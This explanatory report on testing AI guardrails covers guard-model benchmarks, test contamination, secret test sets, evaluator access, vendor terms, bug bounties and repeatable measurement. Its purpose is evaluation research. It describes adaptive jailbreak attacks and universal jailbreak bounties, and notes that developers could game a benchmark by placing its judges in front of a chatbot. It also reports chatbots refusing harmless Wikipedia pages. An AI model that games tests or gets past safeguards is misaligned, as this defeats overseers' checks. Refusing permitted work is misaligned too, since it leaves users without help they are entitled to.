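A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when nearly all items have the same label. If two people each call 93% of items harmful at random, they will agree on about 87% of the items. A high kappa shows that the labellers applied the rules consistently, but they can all make the same mistakes.

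A guardrail's results in one language are weak evidence of how it will perform in others. Young tested only in English. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models in English and Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 score of 87.3 on English prompts and 92.3 on Chinese ones, while Meta's LlamaGuard-4 scored 69.1 on English and 57.4 on Chinese. F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which may have differed between the languages, but that would tend to move both models' scores in the same direction.

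Translating an English test is the cheapest way to add a language. AILuminate's suppliers could combine machine translation with human revision. For Hindi, MLCommons also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts in each of two categories with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists. The main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a layperson's understanding of the culture. The scoring system must also work in the added language, which is a known problem for many African languages.

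### Fixed and adaptive tests

AILuminate tests every chatbot with prompts from the same fixed set, so scores can be compared between products and over time. The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who asks for harmful help directly and one who knows a little about how chatbots resist such requests. They don't imitate an expert who keeps changing the request until something works, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that such a person would succeed substantially more often.

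An adaptive test includes a person or program that revises the prompts according to how the chatbot responds. In a pilot for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used such a program, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Methods that worked on one chatbot often worked less well on another.

Results from adaptive tests are harder to compare because they depend on the tester's skill and the number of tries. But adaptive tests are more realistic, and the tester creates many of the prompts during the test, so the developer cannot have trained on them. A deployer needs a fixed test to choose between two guardrails, and also an adaptive test to find out how the chosen one will stand up to a determined attacker.

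### How test prompts get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a guardrail's training data. It can happen without cheating, because developers need labelled examples of harmful requests and public collections are the easiest place to get them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model in three versions, each trained on a different public collection, and reports results on test sets from the same three collections. This is ordinary practice. Even when no prompt appears in both the training and test portions, the two share an origin and a style. Once the test portion is online, other developers can train on it too.

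*GuardNet* (2026) reports a perfect F1 score for protectai-v2, a widely used detector, on a test that overlapped with public data, and treats this as evidence that the detector had memorised examples. GuardNet's own detector also scored almost perfectly on data with known leakage, but its AUROC was only 0.747 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that the paper describes as unseen. JailbreakBench has been public for years, and Young counts it among the collections that developers may have trained on, so even if the prompts were new to GuardNet's detector, other guardrails may have been trained on them.

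The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the test prompts, including reworded copies, but most vendors don't release that data. The owner of a test can also add a canary, a unique string of characters, to the published files. A model that reproduces the string has probably trained on those files. If testers can see the probability that a model assigns to each word, unusually high probabilities for a prompt's exact wording are another warning sign. Neither the canary check nor the probability check works on a commercial guardrail that returns only a verdict.

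The remaining option is to compare scores on old and new items. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an example from programming contests. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems but none of ten recent ones. The comparison needs no access to training data, but it works only if the new items are as hard as the old ones.

### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

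Young made this comparison for ten guard models, using 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, was right on 91.0% of the published prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 percentage points. The margin of error on the new prompts was about 8 points, so Granite's gap could be due to chance, but Qwen3Guard's is too large for that.

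Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts, while acknowledging that the study cannot prove it. The two groups of prompts differed in other ways too. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts must have been harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guard model that rarely flags anything will do worse on the second group even if it has never seen either. Young's published rates for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to remove this effect:

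| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Gap, in points | Gap on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The last column gives ranges because Young does not report how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap of 26 points nearly disappears, as does Granite's small gap. LlamaGuard caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, and its accuracy fell only because the new group had so few harmless prompts for it to let through. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, so the new harmful prompts were much harder for it.

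Contamination could explain the drop, but a guard model with no contamination could show the same drop because the new prompts were subtler. The public prompts mostly asked for something openly harmful, while many of the new ones looked like ordinary business or research questions. Across all the models, 96.8% of verdicts on the 28 business-style prompts were wrong. Young wrote the new prompts and notes a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to succeed.

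Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples of a prompt that should be refused asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A guard model failed if it let this question through, although many people would call the question sensible. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the new prompts. Because so many of the 145 were labelled harmful, this suggests that two labellers would have disagreed on only about two of them. Even so, labellers following a different policy could have produced different labels.

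Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts, rather than by overall accuracy. The gap between a model's results on existing and new prompts is a poor measure of this, since a model that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. A deployer would learn more from the detection rate on new prompts, alongside the false-positive rate. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only half of all the harmful prompts and was wrong on about a third of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%.

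### Checking the arithmetic

The study's dataset table contains an addition error. It lists 10, 100 and 500 harmless prompts from three sources but gives their total as 510 instead of 610. The table's prompts of all kinds total 1,545, not 1,445.

The stated total is probably correct, judging by other figures in the paper. LlamaGuard-3-8B was right on 21.8% of harmful prompts and 97.3% of harmless ones. With 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, its overall accuracy would be 48.4%, which is the figure Young reports. With 610 harmless prompts, it would be 51.6%. One of the sources therefore probably supplied 100 fewer prompts than the table shows. A later table lists 401 and 299 prompts for two other sources instead of 500 and 200, but both pairs add up to 700.

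None of this overturns the main result, but it shows the value of publishing counts and separate rates. A reader with only the headline accuracy could not have found the error or worked out how the mix of prompts affected the gaps. Young withheld detailed templates for the new prompts to keep attackers from using them, so outsiders cannot check most of the labels on which the 33.8% depends.

### Public prompts, secret prompts and ways between

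Like Young, anyone who makes a test set has to choose between publishing the prompts and keeping them secret. Developers can train on published prompts, deliberately or not. If the prompts stay secret, readers have to trust that they are realistic, correctly labelled and fair to every product.

Truong and colleagues propose that a test's owner keep the prompts and answer keys secret but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose owner protects the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. Secrecy is harder to maintain with chatbots than with students, because a tester who uses a vendor's API sends every question to the vendor, which could record it.

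Four remedies deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Write new prompts for each round | Developers cannot have trained on them | Cost, and scores from different rounds may not be comparable |
| Publish a practice set and hide an official set | Readers can see what the prompts are like | Readers must trust that the hidden set is similar |
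| Give the hidden set to a neutral custodian | Neither the vendor nor a competitor runs the test | The custodian can make mistakes, and still has to send prompts to the system |
| Publish a cryptographic hash in advance | The owner cannot secretly change the prompts after seeing the results | The hash does not show that the prompts are any good |

The American standards agency NIST is a neutral custodian of face recognition tests. It keeps the test images from the participating companies, often even after the test ends, and publishes detailed results. A private company has a conflict of interest if it designs the test while also selling access or advice to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues warn that such a company may shape the test to suit paying clients.

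A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard mathematical function calculates from a file. The owner publishes the hash before the test and can reveal the file later, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states that a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that the owner has no practical way to produce different contents that match it. A plain hash of a short prompt may not hide it, because someone could guess the prompt and hash the guess. The owner therefore adds random characters, known as a salt, to the prompt before calculating the hash.

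*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) used this method for predictions about science. For some of its lists, it made a separate salted fingerprint for each entry, so that it could reveal one without the others, and it recorded the date through the Bitcoin blockchain. The paper notes that sealing a list proves it existed on a certain date, but not that it is right.

The owner of a hidden test could go further and reveal a sample of its prompts for inspection. If the owner chose the sample, it could pick the best prompts. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a system that picks the sample using a public source of random numbers that no single party controls. Several independent servers record when the owner made its commitment, to stop the owner from backdating a commitment once it knows the draw, or making several and showing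 only the one that looks best.

If inspectors examined 100 randomly chosen prompts from a set of 12,000 and found no faults, they could estimate by the rule of three that no more than about 3% of the set, or 360 prompts, is faulty. The owner would then have to replace the 100 prompts because they would no longer be secret. The check also would not show whether the set as a whole covers the right harms.

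### Hiding the prompts from the vendor during the test

None of these remedies stops a vendor from seeing the prompts that a tester sends to its system. Contracts can forbid the vendor from keeping them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that such contracts and a policy of not logging prompts have long kept outside tests confidential at Google, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

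In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced that they had tried a technical alternative on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. They put the model and the test prompts in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware shields the data inside. The auditing institute AVERI ran unpublished AILuminate prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

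This protects both sides' secrets, but it does not help the public judge the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an enclave that ran on Google's own cloud service, so confidence in the result depends on the hardware and on the cryptographic evidence of what ran there. A test of a model inside an enclave covers the public service's filters and account monitoring only if the vendor includes them.

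### Who controls AILuminate

AILuminate has a secret official test set and a practice set, each with 12,000 English prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set and ask MLCommons for the rest. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set and use to look for signs that developers have tuned their systems to the test.

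MLCommons also does not disclose exactly which models judge the answers or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had this information could use the judges as a filter in front of its own chatbot and get a perfect score without making the chatbot fully safe. This is a sound reason for secrecy, but it means readers have to trust the scoring as well as the prompts.

Developers can advertise a grade only if the system they sell has the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a system if its developer breaks the rules. It checks compliance partly through the developers' own declarations.

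MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also restrict everyone who uses the benchmark. They prohibit publishing unofficial results, even those from the small demonstration set, which MLCommons released under an open licence. Developers may share unofficial results internally if they label them as unofficial. Nobody may compare an official result with a result from a different benchmark.

Suppose a university researcher runs the demonstration prompts on a chatbot and finds that it has become less safe since its official test. Publishing this would break the guidelines, even if the researcher fully described the method and called the result unofficial. MLCommons has reason to worry about practice scores, because developers can tune a system to the practice set and then advertise the result. It could address this by requiring a clear label on published scores too.

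The ban's scope is unclear. The guidelines mostly concern the AILuminate name. For one practice test, MLCommons' *Technical Users* says only that the results cannot appear with the organisation's name and trademark. Publishing results without the name might be allowed, but readers would then have trouble telling which test produced them.

Here the owner of the test, not the vendor, decides what the public may read, but the two are not completely separate. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped write the benchmark paper, and one of the three chairs worked at Google. Sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results, though MLCommons also selected four leading developers because of public interest.

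The design could provide a better test for contamination than Young's. Because the practice and official prompts come from the same pool, they should be equally subtle and cover the same harms. If a chatbot gave harmful answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the chatbot would probably have been tuned to the practice set. MLCommons can make that comparison whenever it has both scores, but its guidelines don't allow anyone else to publish the practice score.

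## Getting access and permission to test

A tester needs access to the system as well as a good set of prompts. The amount of access the vendor gives determines which claims about the guardrails the tester can check. The vendor's terms may forbid the test even if anyone can buy the product.

### What each level of access can settle

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the model's internal computations and retrain it freely. An evaluator with no access before release has to wait and test the commercial product.

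The taxonomy is for tests of what harm a model could do, and guardrails get in the way of such tests. It therefore counts the ability to switch off the filters as black-box access. Seeing how the filters respond to each prompt is grey-box access, and testing the filters separately from the model is white-box access. For someone checking a claim about guardrails, the levels work out roughly like this:

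| What the tester can reach | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether a user can get harmful output today | Which guardrail stopped the requests that failed |
| An API with the filters on | How often harmful requests succeed, over thousands of prompts | Which guardrail stopped the rest, and whether the website behaves the same way |
| The same API with the filters off | How much the filters add to the model's own refusals | How the filters treat requests that the model refuses anyway |
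| The filter's verdict or score for each prompt | The filter's detection and false-positive rates, and with scores, its rates at any threshold | Whether someone who could study the filter's workings would find a way through |
| The filter itself, including its weights | How the filter handles any text, even against an attacker who knows how it works | Whether the public service runs the same version |
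| Internal documents | Which version and threshold the vendor says it uses, and its rules for banning accounts | Whether practice matches the documents |

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a chatbot. The model answers 40 of them with the filters off and 2 with the filters on, so the filters stopped 38 of the 40 requests it would otherwise have answered. The other 60 provide no information about the filters, because the model would have refused them anyway. A deployer who wants to use the same filters with a less cautious model needs to know whether the filters would catch those 60 too, so the tester must see the filters' decision on each request.

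Charnock and colleagues grade information separately from access. At the lowest grade, a company only lists its safety measures. Above that, it also discloses how it built its filters and how they performed in its own tests. At the highest grade, it shares its safety training data, including the hostile prompts.

They then combine access and information into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which they match to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. AL1 is nominally black-box access with minimal information, but it includes the filters' design and performance figures because the code calls for outside evaluators to judge how well safety measures work. AL2 adds the filters' responses to individual prompts, and AL3 adds their thresholds and direct access to the filters.

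Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable for leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, along with classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses. No outside evaluator appeared to have had white-box access to a closed model. The survey relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had deeper access under private arrangements.

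What testers can do with their access depends on how much time they have. The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can reuse existing tools and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Short tests of a guardrail favor the vendor, since testers who run out of time find fewer ways past it. During a longer test before release, however, the vendor may change the model while the evaluators are still working on it.

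Many guardrail tests don't need access to a model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count red-teaming a model's guardrails as a black-box method. Finding a hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger, does require access to the internals. For such work they describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. The risk of model theft is therefore a weak reason to refuse an ordinary guardrail test.

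### Verdicts without scores

Guardrails sold as separate products are the easiest to examine. A tester can buy access, send in texts and record the verdicts. Waibl and colleagues compared many guardrails this way. But products that return no scores, such as the Microsoft and Amazon guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested, are hard to compare with one another.

If one such product catches 80% of harmful texts with 5% false positives, and another catches 70% with 1%, a tester can't tell which is the better detector. With scores, the tester could set both to a 1% false positive rate and compare the share of harmful texts each catches.

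Guard models with downloadable weights don't have this problem. A tester can run one privately and use the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score. Kang and colleagues decided against using these scores because they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities are calibrated. If they were, about 80% of the texts scored at 0.8 would be harmful. Calibration matters for interpreting a single score, but it matters less for comparing detection rates at the same false-positive rate, because those depend only on how the scores rank the texts.

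The filters that large AI companies put around their own chatbots are much harder to examine. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study from the project that produced *BELLS-O*, tested five guardrails on the market. It called for more research on individual parts of AI systems, such as monitors, and noted that outsiders could not access these parts at the leading companies. OpenAI offers developers a moderation API, which Kang and colleagues tested. Results from that API would apply to ChatGPT's filters only if OpenAI used the same filters with the same settings there.

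### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". The same list includes terrorism and weapons development. Users who break the rules may lose access, though they can appeal to OpenAI. The company can make exceptions for particular partners, and may require written terms that cover only the approved use.

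The policy does not define unsolicited safety testing. In a later passage about training other AI models, it allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. A researcher who sends 1,000 fixed harmful prompts to the API and counts the refusals is benchmarking a model but also testing its safety without an invitation. An adaptive test is riskier because the tester keeps changing the prompts to get past the safeguards. Read literally, the ban seems to cover much of the academic research on ChatGPT's guardrails.

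The limits on benchmarking also restrict how testers can use their results. OpenAI forbids using its models' output, including output from evaluations, to train substitutes for its models or services. Unless a contract allows it, a tester can't, for example, have an OpenAI model label prompts as safe or unsafe and then use the labels to train a guard model that competes with OpenAI's moderation service.

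Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. OpenAI's usage policies contain no such clause, but OpenAI does ban testing its guardrails. The owner of a benchmark can also restrict the publication of results, as MLCommons does for AILuminate.

Rules like these can deter researchers even when companies seldom enforce them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but reports that some researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. One was an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney suspended the artist repeatedly, without warning or refunds, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

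A researcher whose account is suspended may lose a tool they need for unrelated work. Longpre and colleagues report that some people avoid the most sensitive topics for this reason, or share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. They note that this evidence excludes anyone who was too worried to start.

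Researchers also risk lawsuits, at least in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around technical protections. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a prompt that makes a chatbot produce hateful text may expose no security flaw in the usual sense.

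### The safe harbour proposal

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

The first commitment is a legal safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their research. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

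The other is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise research, even research that goes against its interests. It would restore accounts suspended by mistake and provide a transparent way to appeal.

In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal covers tests for any output that the usage policy normally forbids, whereas most existing protections covered only conventional security flaws, such as those that let attackers break into accounts. It can't protect researchers from criminal law, and in some places knowingly generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

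For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of the legal safe harbour was that the company should not be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that decision for themselves at the time. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. In July 2024, OpenAI still promised protection for research on "model issues" in its policy on Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting flaws. Its current usage policies do not mention a safe harbour, so a researcher would have to look for one in the rules of a particular programme.

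### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer in 2026

Both companies now pay outsiders to find flaws, through programmes known as bug bounties. A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets past a model's guardrails, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of requests. Both companies generally exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties and accept them in private ones:

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Other terms |
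|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Generally excluded | Mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and evasion of account controls |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Application and non-disclosure agreement; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Excluded | Covers flaws in infrastructure and code |
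| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Application and non-disclosure agreement; up to $35,000 |

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Among other things, it covers attacks in which text from a third party, such as a web page, takes control of a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The program is useful to people who test agents, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers.

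OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only the desktop version of its coding tool Codex. It offered $25,000 to the first applicant to find one prompt that got answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions without triggering its moderation. In July, OpenAI made the temporary programme ongoing and doubled the reward.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced public model, with the same classifiers as the public version. They may tell others that the programme exists and that they are taking part. They need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, or to reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. A participant who finds a serious weakness can therefore get paid for it but needs Anthropic's permission to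 warn deployers.

People outside the programme can also report jailbreaks to Anthropic by email, although an address for reports does not amount to permission to test.

A bounty also produces different evidence from a test. A single winner shows that a universal jailbreak exists. If nobody wins, readers can't conclude much without knowing how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent. A bounty doesn't measure a detection rate, because participants have no reason to report failed attempts, and it doesn't measure false positives. Both private programmes cover only biology, so their results are weak evidence about guardrails against fraud or self-harm.

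OpenAI has invited testers in other ways, including through a network of outside red-teamers it selects from applicants. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions the work and decides who gets it, and some members may contribute only five to ten hours a year.

The closest thing to the 2024 proposal is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, including Anthropic, published it in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties bring claims. The announcement named no adopters, and its list of commitments did not mention account bans.

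HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or to withdraw protection retroactively. But adopting the safe harbour doesn't change what a programme covers, so a company could display HackerOne's badge and still exclude jailbreaks. New programmes automatically get HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research, whereas companies have to opt in to the AI version.

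Anthropic's security policy of May 2026, which HackerOne hosts, doesn't indicate that Anthropic has adopted the AI version. In the policy, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort. Longpre and colleagues had objected to this condition two years earlier. The policy is less restrictive about publication than the jailbreak programme. Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose security flaws but asks them to wait for its written confirmation.

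### Telling a tester from an attacker

In a vendor's logs, a researcher who sends hundreds of requests for malware looks like a criminal doing the same thing. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, banned users could make the same claim. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main difficulty with protecting researchers' accounts. Charnock and colleagues add that a dishonest evaluator could misuse a model supplied without safeguards, and that details of a filter's weaknesses could leak from an honest one. Supervising outsiders also takes up the vendor's staff time.

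Under the main proposals, permission to test would be conditional. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours against both lawsuits and account bans, but only for testers who can show that they met stated conditions. A criminal who claimed to be a researcher would fail those conditions and get no protection. Companies could promise safe harbours in their contracts now, without waiting for new laws.

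Judging testers afterwards works less well for the most dangerous material. Someone who obtains usable instructions for a biological weapon still has them after the vendor closes their account. This is a good reason to approve testers in advance for biology, but a much weaker reason to require permission before someone checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or writes racist jokes, because those answers give the tester nothing dangerous.

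Registration could make testers much easier to identify. Anthropic already requires participants in its security bounty to sign up with a HackerOne email address and put their username in every request, so that it can recognise them in its logs. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could vet researchers, give them access through special API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

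Independent review of bans would help because an appeal to the company that imposed the ban leaves the decision with the party that the research may embarrass. Longpre and colleagues therefore want independent reviewers involved, whether researchers get approval beforehand or appeal after a suspension. HackerOne tells companies and researchers who can't agree on whether research was done in good faith to look to established best practices, but it doesn't provide anyone to settle the dispute.

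Registration also changes what a test can measure. If the vendor exempts registered testers from bans, they can't find out how quickly it would have caught an unknown attacker. The vendor could instead record when it would have banned them, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for red teams. The vendor might also, deliberately or not, apply stricter filters to accounts it knows belong to testers. Testers could check for this by repeating a sample of their prompts from ordinary accounts, but the vendor would have to agree in advance without knowing which accounts they were.

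## Running a test that others can repeat

Someone who doubts a published guardrail result can check it in three ways. They can rerun the same code on the same data, which catches mistakes in the calculation. They can apply the same method to new data, such as new prompts about the same harms, to see whether the result depended on the original prompts. Or they can test the conclusion with a different method, such as asking experts to attack a filter that did well on a fixed set of prompts. Agreement between different methods is the most convincing because the methods are unlikely to share a flaw.

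If a guard model's weights can be downloaded, others can rerun the original prompts on the same model, rescore the saved answers, and test new prompts. Rerunning the original prompts is harder with a hosted service, because the vendor may have changed the service since the original test, so sending them again is a new measurement. Anyone with the saved answers can still rescore them and should get exactly the original figures. A tester who writes new prompts should also resend some of the old ones on the same day. If the old prompts still give the old result, a change in the service probably doesn't explain a different result on the new ones.

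### What to record

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. In February 2026 they listed among their points of agreement that evaluations should be "transparent and, in principle, repeatable", according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Their detailed advice followed in July, in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It excludes tests of safeguards, even simple refusal tests, but leaving out the details it asks for can distort a guardrail test too:

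- The version of the model and the guardrail. Vendors can point a name at a new model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten successive releases in nineteen months. Testers should use a dated version name where one exists, and save the name that the service returns with each answer.
- The date, because the behaviour behind even a dated name can change.
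- The hosting provider. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a test through Azure could credit OpenAI's model with blocks made by Microsoft. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running the same downloadable model, and their scores on a mathematics test differed by up to 9.5 points.
- The numerical precision. Hosts often round a model's weights to save memory, which engineers call quantization. When *HindsightBench* (2026) compared one model at three levels of precision, a behavioural measure stayed stable between the 8-bit and 4-bit versions but not between the 8-bit and 16-bit ones. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed its precision.
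- The system prompt. The French government's chatbot comparison site, *compar:IA* (2026), at first ran open models without system prompts, while commercial models usually came with their own. This may have put the open models at a disadvantage.
- The settings and the number of repeats. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying 7.8% of the time at temperature zero and 19.4% at a temperature of one. Sending each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three tries per prompt for benchmarks and ten for decisions about deployment.
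- The raw outputs. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied bias in chatbots' investment decisions and found 251 answers, out of 248,400, in the wrong format. Discarding them would have skewed one model's result, because its faulty answers were concentrated among certain kinds of founder.
- The scoring rule, including any judge model and its instructions. Testers may disagree about whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

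### Guardrails that change without notice

Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change to a deployed system a silent update, even if the change is a new filter that leaves the model's weights the same. They examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one described in the safety report. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had tested.

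Facchini shows how quickly a result can become impossible to repeat. The study tested four models in September 2025 by asking them whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired by their vendors and a hosting service had withdrawn a third. OpenAI still offered the fourth, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, so Facchini sent it the same prompts. In 2025 it had given founders with French names more money than founders with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations, but in 2026 it no longer showed this preference.

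A further run five weeks later differed much less, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the change. The overall pattern of bias also changed by more than chance would explain. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because no individual preference passed the study's strictest test. Facchini also hadn't saved the version name returned with the 2025 answers, so only the original code shows which model produced them.

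Facchini uses "version drift" for cases where the vendor changes how it serves the same model, and "product drift" for cases where the vendor replaces or removes the model behind a name. Outsiders usually can't tell from the model's answers which has happened.

Auditors can sometimes detect that a hosted model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent an hourly request to each of 189 hosted models for more than four months and tracked the probabilities that the models assigned to possible next words. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be stable. This method is cheap, but it can't show whether a guardrail became weaker, and it would miss a change made only to a separate filter.

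### Tracking refusals over a summer

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, measured refusals directly. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page, starting a new round every two weeks. They tested DeepSeek in English and Chinese. Every week they also gave the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter developers can use separately. Wikipedia pages are rarely harmful, so the study mainly measures how much harmless text these systems block.

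Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The moderation endpoint stayed constant between announced updates, but the chatbots' refusals changed. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing 20% of the pages about abortion, up from none, and GPT-4.1 was soon refusing 30% of them. OpenAI had announced none of these changes. Both subjects were in the news, but the researchers could only speculate about the cause.

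These percentages describe very few pages. The 20% of abortion pages that GPT-5 refused were two pages, and the researchers collected at most ten pages for most topics. They also sent each page only once per round, so they checked the abortion result by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | In the regular rounds | Refused outright, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
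| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

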